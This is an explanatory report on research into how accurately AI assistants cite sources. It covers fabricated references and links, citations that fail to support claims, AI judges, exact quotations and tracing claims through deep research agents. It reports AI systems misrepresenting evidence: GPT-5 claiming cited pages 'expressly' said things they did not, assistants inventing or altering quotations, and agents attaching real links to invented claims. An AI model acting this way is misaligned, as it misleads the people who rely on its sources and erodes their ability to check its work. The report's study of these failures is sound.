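AttrScore is small enough to run on one local machine, yet it separated good SciFact citations from bad ones about as well as GPT-4o once the researchers adjusted both to be equally strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with eight general-purpose models, the most expensive of which cost 49 times as much per judgment as the cheapest.

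They started with a long report on 25 subjects and introduced errors into about 60 percent of its claims. One altered claim described the Taylor series, a tool from calculus, as a finite sum, although the cited textbook page called it infinite. The judges had to decide separately whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. A panel of six models proposed the correct answers, and a human reviewer checked them.

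The judges' F1 scores on support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with overlapping margins of error, so the study found no clear winner. GPT-5-mini, the third-cheapest judge, scored highest on relevance. The judges caught between 86 percent and nearly all of the altered claims, depending on the type of error. Their main fault was rejecting 18 to 47 percent of good citations. If those rates held elsewhere, an assistant with flawless citations would be marked wrong on roughly a fifth to a half of them.

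The test used a single document full of deliberate errors, and two of the eight judges were also on the panel. The test's result is still a good reason to choose a verifier by testing it on labeled examples rather than by its price.

### The right case but the wrong page

Lawyers cite the exact page of a decision, so researchers can create citations that are wrong in only one small respect, such as the page number. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs so that some pointed to an unrelated case, some to another case cited in the same document, and some to a different page of the correct case. Fourteen model configurations then read the cited text and decided whether it supported the claim.

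The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases. In court opinions, they caught 74 to 93 percent of the substitutions from the same document but only 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages. In briefs, they caught 52 to 83 percent of the wrong pages. These last figures may be slightly low because some altered pages could support the claim by chance. Three legal analysts labeled a small sample and agreed with the intended answers 84 to 88 percent of the time.

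Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 caught 60 percent of wrong pages in court opinions when it reasoned at length before answering, up from 49 percent. The models in the study are no longer the leading ones, and current models may do better.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether their judgments were right. In one example, a lawyer's sentence quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation led to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page. In about two-thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed, it claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" said something that was not there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have been wrongly reassured.

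Verma then told the models to check the page itself and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. Every model caught more wrong pages but also rejected more valid citations. GPT-4.1, for example, caught 66 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 38 percent, while its false alarm rate rose from 11 to 23 percent.

If 10 of the 100 citations in a filing pointed to the wrong page, GPT-4o would catch about six of the errors and raise 31 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about four and raise four false alarms. These estimates use the rates Verma measured on court opinions with the original instructions. A lawyer using either model would still have to read the cited pages.

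An ordinary text search, with no model, would have caught some of these errors. Most of the wrong-page citations included a quotation, and in 92 percent of the ones that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the cited page.

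## How often are assistants' citations wrong?

An assistant with web search now rarely cites a page that doesn't exist, but the page may not support the claim. Recent audits have found rates of unsupported citations from about 10 percent to well over half. Much of that range comes from differences in what each study counted.

None of these audits covers the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 families, which led the field in December 2026. The newest models, tested in September 2026, were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. Most of the other results are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

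### Do the cited sources exist?

The highest rates of invention come from models writing references from memory. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and collected 375,440. Between 14 and 95 percent were invalid, depending on the model. The researchers' software searched for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and rejected the reference unless it found a title more than 90 percent similar. Few real papers fail this test, since it rejected only 0.4 percent of the references in published papers, compared with 50.3 percent of the models' references. But the software compared only titles, so it counted a real title credited to the wrong people as valid.

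*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reported lower fabrication rates, from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. The March 2026 audit checked the titles, authors and years of 69,557 references from ten models against three scholarly databases. The references covered structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The rates are probably too high, because Naser counted every reference without a confirmed match as fabricated, even if the software found a "probable" match. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of these references, and it found that 71 of 75 probable matches were real, as were 8 of 75 references with no match.

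The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, the models gave no formal references in any of 3,030 responses. When the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work, they fabricated 74.1 percent of references, compared with 55.0 percent for "seminal and foundational" work. All ten models did worse on recent work. A likely reason is that many documents in the training data mention a famous paper, while a recent one may be missing altogether. (Both percentages exceed the 41.7 percent for the whole audit, presumably because they cover only some of the prompts.)

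Models also fabricate more references on obscure subjects. Naser cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of references on major depression but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Newer models don't always fabricate less. GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-4o-mini, which fabricated 45.3 percent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, at 48.8 percent. Checking for agreement between models worked well, since a reference that at least three of them gave was real 95.6 percent of the time. But this check probably favors famous papers, which scholars are least likely to need help finding.

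A model with search can copy a web address from its results instead of composing one. In April 2026 Rao and colleagues published an audit that used 100 research questions to test ten commercial systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now replaced by newer models. They counted an address as fabricated if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine had no copy. By this measure, the systems fabricated between 3.0 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search) and 13.3 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research) of their addresses. The totals for the ten systems add up to 23,269 addresses, fewer than the 53,090 in the paper's abstract.

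The two deep research agents among the ten systems together fabricated 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the other eight systems. Google's agent accounts for most of that difference, because it supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' links. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5 percent, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, so deep research does not necessarily produce more fabricated links.

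Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive can make them too high. A later study suggests that this happens. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied similar categories to 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also put 1,000 users' prompts to models from the same four companies, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In both settings, only 1 to 2 percent of the cited addresses were classed as fabricated. Some of these came from the search results, not from the model's memory. Search engines normally return pages that existed at some point, so a few of these addresses probably belonged to real pages that had disappeared.

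Search can make a large difference. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote references from memory, Naser could not confirm 56.8 percent of them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model as a research agent with web search, and 98.9 percent of its links worked. It is easier to provide a working link than a scholarly reference that can be confirmed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

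Software can catch most of the remaining dead links before the user sees them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures leave out links the tool could not classify, often because a site blocked it. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

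### Do the sources support the claims?

A model that finds real sources can still cite the wrong one for a claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, an audit from June, Jeong (2026) tested separately whether cited sources existed and whether they supported the claims. Three models with publicly available weights (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) used biomedical databases to attempt unsettled research questions. Their answers contained 4,863 identifiers, mostly for journal articles and clinical trials, of which about 35 (0.7 percent) were fabricated. Jeong's first count of fabrications was more than ten times too high because the software had treated a database's temporary refusals to respond as missing records.

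An AI judge then read the title and abstract of each real source and decided whether it supported the claim. With GLM-5.1 as the judge, 15.9 percent of the citations pointed to the wrong paper, one that did not support the claim at all. With Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 10.6 percent. In one case, a model correctly reported that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91 percent effective and named the right trial, but the identifier led to an ophthalmology study that did not mention a vaccine.

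These rates leave out citations that only partly supported the claim. GLM-5.1 rated 46.7 percent of citations partly supportive and 37.4 percent fully supportive. An abstract omits much of a paper, so some of the partly supportive citations may have had full support in the text. But reading the full text did not reduce the wrong-paper rate, which was 16.1 percent in a sample of 149. The overall rate mostly reflects one model, DeepSeek-V4, which produced 3,342 of the 4,649 citations that the first judge assessed. Its wrong-paper rate was 13.1 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for Qwen3.6. People without medical expertise who checked a small sample flagged fewer errors than the AI judges. Jeong had GPT-5.5 and two other leading commercial agents attempt the hardest questions but did not audit their citations.

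Research agents that write literature surveys can make a cruder version of the same error. *BizSage* (September 2026), which introduces an agent for business research, checks 20 surveys from each of several systems. A rival agent, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five references, but about 40 percent of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. BizSage's developers had an interest in the comparison because it included their own agent, which invented none of its 894 references.

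Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC tested 14 models as web research agents in May 2026. The agents answered 130 questions, and an AI judge compared their sentences with the cited pages. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported the facts only 39 to 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5 Mini lowest.

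These scores may be too harsh. The judge counted uncertain claims as failures, and it tested a citation at the end of a passage against all the uncited sentences before it. AI judges can also be too strict, as the last section showed. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand but give no error rate.

The same study found that more searching made the citations worse. The share of GPT-5.4's claims that had support fell from about 79 percent with at most two tool calls, which include searches, to 17 percent with up to 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80 to 58 percent. The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic, so a user who glanced at them would not have noticed the decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute it to information overload. Another possibility is that longer searches lead to more detailed claims, which are harder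 to support. Either way, a long list of sources is not evidence that a deep research report is reliable.

In the donated conversations and test prompts, Amani and colleagues found that the citation immediately after a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases. It is unclear from the paper whether this is a share of all claims or only of those with some support. Many other claims were supported by another citation in the same answer or by a page the assistant had found but not cited. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any of these pages, and those claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy. The judges were small, older models from the same four companies, though they agreed with human annotators on 93 percent of a sample. Not every claim needs a source, so these figures overstate the number of faulty citations, but they show that a link can be next to the wrong sentence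 even when the assistant has found the right page.

### Can exact quotations solve the problem?

One remedy is to make the assistant quote the words it relies on, so that the user can check the claim without opening the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 14 models, including the newest ones in these audits. They gave each model relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked it 222 questions that another model had written from those guidelines. Each clinical claim had to come with a short exact quotation. Software checked that the quotation was exact, and an AI judge decided whether it supported every point of the claim. The judge agreed closely with two human annotators on 70 cases.

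Most of the models copied accurately. All quotations from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed the wording check, which allowed small differences in formatting, compared with 69 percent of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. These results are encouraging for newsrooms because they suggest that a recent model can quote exactly when it is given the text and instructed to do so.

But the quotations often supported only part of the claim. Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98.0 percent of its claims, yet the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. The rate of full support was 33.1 percent for Kimi K3, 73.5 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 78.3 percent for GPT-5-mini, the best of the 14. In a typical failure, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose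 but did not mention 12 weeks.

The missing evidence was usually in the guidelines. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1 percent. Most of Opus 5's failures were therefore incomplete quotations rather than invented medical advice. A clinician who relied on the quotation alone would still not know which details it left out. Telling the models that each quotation must support every point helped most of them somewhat but did not eliminate the problem. Zhang and colleagues call their test close to a best case because the guidelines contained the answers. A model searching the open web may not find a source that contains the answer.

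The following table shows how differently the four main studies defined success.

| Study | What the judge compared | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong | A claim and the abstract of the cited paper | At least partial support | 84.1 or 89.4 percent, depending on the judge |
| Onweller and colleagues | A sentence and the cited web page | Support for the facts, with no uncertainty | 39 to 77 percent (commercial models) |
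| Amani and colleagues | A single claim and the page cited right after it | The page supports the claim | 30 to 46 percent |
| Zhang and colleagues | A sentence and the exact quotations attached to it | The quotations support every point | 13 to 78 percent |

Even the ranking of models changes from one test to another. GPT-5-mini came last among the commercial models in Onweller and colleagues' study and first in Zhang and colleagues'. Onweller's test required it to find pages on the open web and combine them into a report, whereas Zhang's supplied the right text and required it only to choose what to quote. A professional choosing an assistant should look for a test that resembles the intended work.

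### Are the sources any good?

A citation can exist and support the claim but still come from a propaganda site. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims about subjects prone to misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine (*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, EACL, 2026). The researchers asked about each claim in several ways, sometimes posing as a fact-checker and sometimes as a person who already believed it. They then looked up the cited websites in a database of media ratings, excluding unrated sites.

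Perplexity chose the most credible sources. About 86 percent of its rated sources counted as credible and 0.7 percent as not credible, with the rest in between. For GPT-5 the figures were 71 and 2 percent. With its slower "thinking" mode on, 86 percent of GPT-5's sources were credible, compared with 70 percent without it. Posing as a believer made little difference.

GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per answer, so even at a rate of 2 percent, 15 percent of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets. Vykopal and colleagues also measured groundedness, meaning whether the cited pages supported each statement. They counted support from credible and non-credible sites separately because an assistant that repeats a propaganda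 site accurately would otherwise get a perfect groundedness score.

### How do assistants handle the news?

In 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, compared eight AI search engines and concluded in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* that all eight were bad at citing news. A much larger study, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, followed that October. The union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluate answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main results cover 2,709 answers to 30 common questions, given in May and June 2025 by versions that are now well out of date.

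The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 percent. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 24 percent, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15 percent each. Without Gemini, the overall sourcing figure would have been about 18 percent.

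An answer could fail on sourcing because a source didn't support it, because it gave no sources, or because it made a claim about its sources that nobody could verify. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, and cited a working link to the Wikipedia page about Yle. The test may have encouraged this mistake, because each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

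Quotations were also unreliable. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12 percent had significant errors in those quotes. The rate ranged from 4 percent for Copilot to 20 percent for Gemini. Perplexity's answer about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham included two quotations that appeared in none of the cited sources. It also altered a third, changing a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". Under the Reuters rule on quotations, a journalist could not have printed any of the three.

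The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test. Among answers the BBC evaluated, the share with any significant issue fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent about six months later. The comparison is rough because the rounds differed in size (362 answers, then 237) and the first used paid versions of some assistants.

These figures describe whole answers, so they look worse than rates for single citations. If 5 percent of an assistant's citations were bad and errors occurred independently, an answer with eight citations would have a 1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 34 percent, chance of containing at least one bad citation. So 31 percent of answers could have sourcing problems even if the error rate per citation were much lower. That rate can't be calculated from the EBU report's figure, which also counts answers with no sources.

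For the more recent *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and manually evaluated answers to 22 of them. Repeated testing can catch day-to-day changes that a single test might miss. Full Fact found that many answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources, and some presented outdated information as current.

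### Do human authors do better?

Scholars misreport their sources too. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas found that 16.9 percent of quotations in medical papers were inaccurate and 8.0 percent were seriously inaccurate. They counted any statement that an author attributes to a reference as a quotation, with or without quotation marks, so the study measured whether references supported the statements attributed to them.

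Of the citations from Jeong's biomedical agents, 10.6 to 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. That is close to the overall error rate in the medical papers, but Jeong counted only citations that gave no support at all, so the medical papers' 8.0 percent rate of serious errors is the closer comparison. If partial support also counted as an error, the agents' rate would be above 60 percent by the first judge's ratings. That judge may have been stricter than the people who checked the medical papers, and it was usually given only an abstract.

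The medical papers had also been revised and usually peer reviewed, while the agents' answers were uncorrected first drafts. In a fairer test, which none of these audits ran, researchers and assistants would answer the same questions, and the same judges would check both sets of citations without knowing who had written them.

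## Can a user trace a claim back to where it came from?

A working link may lead to a page that isn't the claim's original source. To trace a claim, a user needs to know its original source, the passage that supports it, and the date and version of the document. The user also needs to know about every summary in between, including the assistant's own, because shortening or rewriting a text can change its meaning.

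### From the evaluation to the answer

The (imaginary) Eastmere figure could reach a user like this:

| Text | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, February 2025 | Among residents who took up the free pass, car journeys in 2024 were 12 percent lower than in the year before. | |
| Press release | Residents with a free bus pass made 12 percent fewer car journeys. | The year is missing |
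| News report | Free buses cut car journeys by 12 percent, the transport authority announced. | The figure now covers everyone, and a difference has become an effect |
| Syndicated copy on another site | The same words | The link to the press release is missing |
| Assistant's notes | Eastmere: free buses cut car journeys 12% (2025) | The year of publication has replaced the year of the result |
| Answer | In 2025, free bus travel cut car journeys in Eastmere by 12 percent. | The link leads to the syndicated copy |

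A user who opens the link finds the same figure in almost the same words and has little reason to look further. The user would have to find the press release or the evaluation to learn that the figure covers only pass-holders, and the copy links to neither. If the authority later corrected the figure to 9 percent, the copy would probably still give the old one.

Researchers have observed several of these steps in real assistants. Columbia Journalism Review reported that chatbots in the Tow Center's 2025 test sometimes linked to copies of news articles on Yahoo News or AOL. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. Assistants seem to cite press releases less often. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Barely Cites Syndicated News Or Press Releases* describes an analysis of 4 million AI citations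 by the software vendor BuzzStream, in which releases distributed through syndication services hardly appeared. But a news report that an assistant cites may still be based on a press release.

A source on the same subject can also give a different figure. In February 2026 Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90.4 percent correctly without ever citing the BBC, possibly because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. About a third of the chatbots' errors came from using a source on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language maritime reports said 10 to 12 percent. A chatbot that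 relied on the English reports repeated them accurately but got the BBC's figure wrong. The chatbots also confused the date of an event with the date of publication, and in one case gave 35.76 kilometers as 40.

AI wrote some of the summaries in the chain. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that about 16 percent of the sources AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated. These pages may be accurate, but they may also condense other pages without naming them.

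Assistants could easily show more about where a claim came from than they do. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) found that 52 percent of responses about Canadian news linked to at least one Canadian page, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. When asked for the outlet's name, the models gave it in 74 to 97 percent of cases.

### Where errors enter a deep research report

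Software can record each step inside a deep research system, so people can find where a claim changed. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues did this for Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a public benchmark. In each system, material passes from searchers to researchers to an orchestrator (see the first section).

They tested each agent only against the material it had received. The test assumes that this material is correct, so an agent that accurately repeats an earlier agent's mistake passes. For each sentence that needs a source, an AI judge looks for supporting passages in the agent's inputs and then checks what happened to their citations. A sentence can fail in four ways:

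- **Hallucination:** the inputs do not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the supporting passages had citations, but the agent dropped them all. AI-Q's orchestrator did this when it paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and left out the link to the letter.
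- **Insufficient citations:** the agent gave a citation, but not every one the sentence needed. One note stated that the consulting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, about 0.5 percent of its annual fee income, and cited PwC's press release. The release contained the investment but not the percentage, which came from documents the note did not cite.

A hallucination may be false. The other three errors can leave a user with a true claim and no way to trace it.

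Agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In AI-Q, 3.8 percent of the snippets extracted from single pages were faulty, compared with 62.0 percent of sentences that summarized several search results together and 70.8 percent of sentences in the researchers' notes. Part of this difference comes from the test, because a snippet keeps its source and can fail only by losing necessary context. But MS-Agent's searcher wrote summaries of single pages, and only 0.9 percent of those sentences contained mistakes. This suggests that combining documents causes many of the mistakes, although the two systems used different tools for summarizing.

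AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9 percent of its sampled sentences, a much lower rate than the researcher agents, yet 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports were traced to it. This is partly because many of the researchers' mistakes never reached the report. The tracing method also starts at the orchestrator, works backward and stops at the first agent that made a mistake, so if a researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a claim, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

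About 70 percent of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. Nearly all of the MS-Agent orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and some MS-Agent reports cited the ID codes of internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit used one small model throughout, and 95 percent of its final-report errors were hallucinations, often precise statistics cited to sources that did not contain them.

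One of AI-Q's errors passed through all three stages. A search tool's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into shared databases, which was in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links to two real articles. The orchestrator then summarized the researcher's note accurately, kept both links and added a third. In another case, a researcher invented commands for a Google cloud service, and the orchestrator reduced them to a vaguer sentence that was harder to recognize as invented.

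Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. They gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researchers' notes and, separately, added an instruction not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 percent | 87.6 percent | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7 percent | 94.1 percent | 52.4 |
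| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6 percent | 91.0 percent | 52.6 |

Both changes require little effort, and neither made the reports noticeably worse. However, the standard errors for recall were three to four points, not much smaller than the five-point gain. Even after the repairs, about 30 percent of the claims that needed a source lacked full support.

The search for the origin of errors covered only 20 questions, all in English, and up to about 200 sentences per agent, and it left out tables. GPT-5-mini was the judge, and its labels matched the human annotators' final labels on 76 percent of 50 sentences from AI-Q. The researchers reported no such check for the other two systems. They also didn't test commercial assistants, which may fail in different places.

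The method also can't trace a claim beyond the pages the system retrieved. In the Eastmere example, it could reveal that the assistant's notes gave the publication year as the year of the result, but not that the news report had left out the pass-holders.

### Why a log is not enough

A log of the pages an assistant opened can't show which page a claim came from. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, make this criticism of W3C PROV, a web standard for recording which documents, activities and agents produced an output. They propose that research agents also store a link between each claim and the passages that support or contradict it. An evaluation would then check how many claims have such links, whether the links are sound, whether the report reveals conflicts between sources, and how much effort an audit takes.

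Linking a claim to its evidence is difficult because an agent may paraphrase, combine and compress the evidence before using it. A search for matching words will then miss the connection. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, describes reliably tracing individual claims through long agent runs as an open problem.

### Exact quotations

An assistant can make a claim easier to trace by quoting the source beside it. In a September 2026 test of this approach with clinical guidelines by Zhang and colleagues, most models copied accurately, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim.

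Claude Opus 5 made 401 claims that their quotations did not fully support. In 347 of them, the claim added something that the quotation did not contain. Another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than it was, nine applied a recommendation to too many people, and five presented an association as a cause. Another model, GLM-5.2, gave exact doses for two statins in one claim, although the quotation named only the drugs. Longer claims generally had less complete support, but length did not fully explain the differences between models, since Opus 5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on short, medium and long claims.

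Unlike a bare link to a long guideline, the quotations make these gaps visible, at least to a reader who compares the two texts point by point.

But an exact quotation can still mislead out of context. Suppose the Eastmere evaluation has a section headed "Results for pass-holders" with the sentence "Car journeys were 12 percent lower than in the year before." An assistant could copy that sentence perfectly and present it as a result for the whole town. Zhang and colleagues' test would probably miss the error, because the judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotation. A judge or reader would also need the surrounding text to catch it.

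The study also did not measure whether quotations helped clinicians check answers faster or catch more mistakes.

### Unfolding the evidence behind a citation

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) lets readers uncover the evidence in stages. When a reader clicks on a cited sentence, the software breaks it into separate claims. For each claim, colored bars show how many excerpts from the answer's sources support or contradict it, and whether each source provides the evidence itself or cites someone else for it. The reader can read the excerpts and open a paper at the relevant passage, with a short explanation beside it. If an excerpt relies on another study, the reader can expand it to see passages from that study.

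This last feature deals directly with lost provenance. It could show, for example, that five papers supporting a claim all cite the same experiment.

Fifteen students, most of them doctoral or medical students, tried the system on answers to scientific questions. They also used ChatDOC, a tool for asking questions about a collection of papers, which the researchers had loaded with the same sources. With each tool, the students had ten minutes to examine the evidence for one claim. They then rewrote the claim from memory to reflect what they had read, and an outside doctoral student graded the rewritten claims without knowing which tool the students had used for each.

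The new design led to better revisions, with an average grade of 4.00 compared with 2.87 for ChatDOC. The revisions were also more specific and more accurate, though they did not contain significantly more evidence. All 15 students looked at second-hand evidence, and 12 expanded at least one excerpt to see the study behind it. Students correctly answered 51.3 percent of questions about the evidence after using the new design, compared with 17.3 percent after using ChatDOC. That comparison favors the new design, because Kambhamettu and colleagues chose the questions from the excerpts it displayed.

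The students used the whole system at once, so the study can't show which features helped. It involved only two claims, and the researchers told the students to examine the evidence, which people may not do on their own. The prototype was too slow for everyday use, and the researchers covered only 74.5 percent of the second-hand sources, even after finding some of them manually.

A more basic limit is that the system shows only evidence from the answer's sources and the works they cite. If the assistant overlooked the studies on one side of a debate, the bars will probably make the evidence look more one-sided than it is. The approach may also work less well for news, because a rewritten press release may not mention its source, whereas scientific papers usually cite the studies they rely on.

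### How much text should a citation cover?

A citation can point to a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Sentences seem easiest to check, and many tests of citation quality require short passages. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether requiring short passages makes the citations worse. They divided documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and had four open models answer questions and cite the blocks. Longer blocks contain more evidence, so the researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text in total.

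One- and two-sentence blocks gave the worst citations. Blocks of four or eight sentences, about the length of a paragraph, gave the best in 12 of 16 comparisons. The best block size raised the combined score for citation recall and precision by 2 to 97 percent over the shortest blocks available, with a median of 40 percent. The answers were about as accurate either way.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a sentence often depends on the sentences around it. In one example, a model cited the sentence that introduced a man called Alberic III, but the relationship the question was about appeared in the following sentences. The answer was correct, but the citation did not support it. This dependence may also help explain why the short quotations in the clinical test were so often incomplete, though neither study tested that.

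The best block size depended on the task. For one of the larger models, summaries of government reports worked best with 16-sentence blocks, while questions that required linking facts from different documents worked best with four-sentence blocks. Block size also changed which model scored higher. In one set of comparisons, the smallest model beat the largest 0.536 to 0.393 with two-sentence blocks but lost 0.547 to 0.694 with four-sentence blocks. A test that allows only one block size may therefore rank assistants in the wrong order for a user's purpose.

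Some of the gain probably comes from the scoring, because the precision measure counts a whole block as relevant if any part of it is, which favors longer blocks. Wang and colleagues reply that citation recall, which does not have this bias, usually fell again with the longest blocks. That is good evidence that blocks can be too long, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from short to medium blocks is real. The models also always received the complete document, so the study didn't test whether they could find the right source.

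More importantly for a professional, nobody timed people checking the citations. When statements cited 8 to 15 sentences one at a time, the models picked out about nine separate sentences, of which only 30 to 39 percent were relevant. A user would have to find all nine and discard most of them. But the researchers who labeled the citations had the impression that they had to search blocks of 16 or more sentences for the relevant part. Highlighting the key sentence within its paragraph might avoid both problems. The attribution gradients prototype does something similar when it opens a paper at a highlighted excerpt, but its study did not compare excerpts of different lengths.

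## Do assistants say when they are unsure, and does it help?

Highlighting the key sentence makes one citation quicker to check, but a user with 45 citations also needs to know which to open first. Flagging uncertainty, the last of the three duties, should help. The assistant needs to say why it is unsure, rather than just "possibly", because the user's next step depends on the reason.

### Four kinds of doubt

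Journalists have standard wording for each kind of doubt, and an assistant could use something similar for the Eastmere figure.

| What the user needs to know | How a newsroom might put it | What an assistant could write |
|---|---|---|
| The sources conflict | Police put the crowd at 5,000, while organizers said it was 20,000. | The evaluation says 12 percent, but a later correction says 9 percent. |
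| The source is weak | The newspaper could not independently confirm the report. | The only source for this figure is an anonymous forum post. |
| The search found nothing | A search of court records found no such case. | I searched the transport authority's website and found no figure for the whole town. |
| The model itself is unsure | It was not immediately clear which year the figure covered. | The table has no date, and I may have the wrong year. |

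An assistant that finds two conflicting answers should report both. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of assistants that search company documents, includes a question about the date of an event. A memo puts it on October 28, while a website notice says it has moved to October 29. An answer passes if it reports both dates and fails if it gives only October 28. A better answer would add that the notice seems to replace the memo.

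When sources conflict, what the user should do depends on why. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) separates outdated information, factual errors and real disagreements of opinion or research. It also includes answers that differ without contradicting each other, for instance because the answer depends on the city and the time of day. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts a conflict as missed if the agent blends the sources into one conclusion without qualification. The assistant doesn't have to refuse the question. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, accepts a clear report of the conflict as proper abstention.

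*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) gives models a simple ranking of sources, with official bodies, peer-reviewed journals and major news outlets at the top and blogs, forums, marketing pages and social media at the bottom. The ranking is only a rough guide, since a bus company's marketing page is a good source for the company's fares but a poor one for its effect on traffic. Nick Hagar, who studies AI in newsrooms at Northwestern University, doubts that models make even basic distinctions between sources. He says in CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) that a model "flattens everything into just one equal plane of source material".

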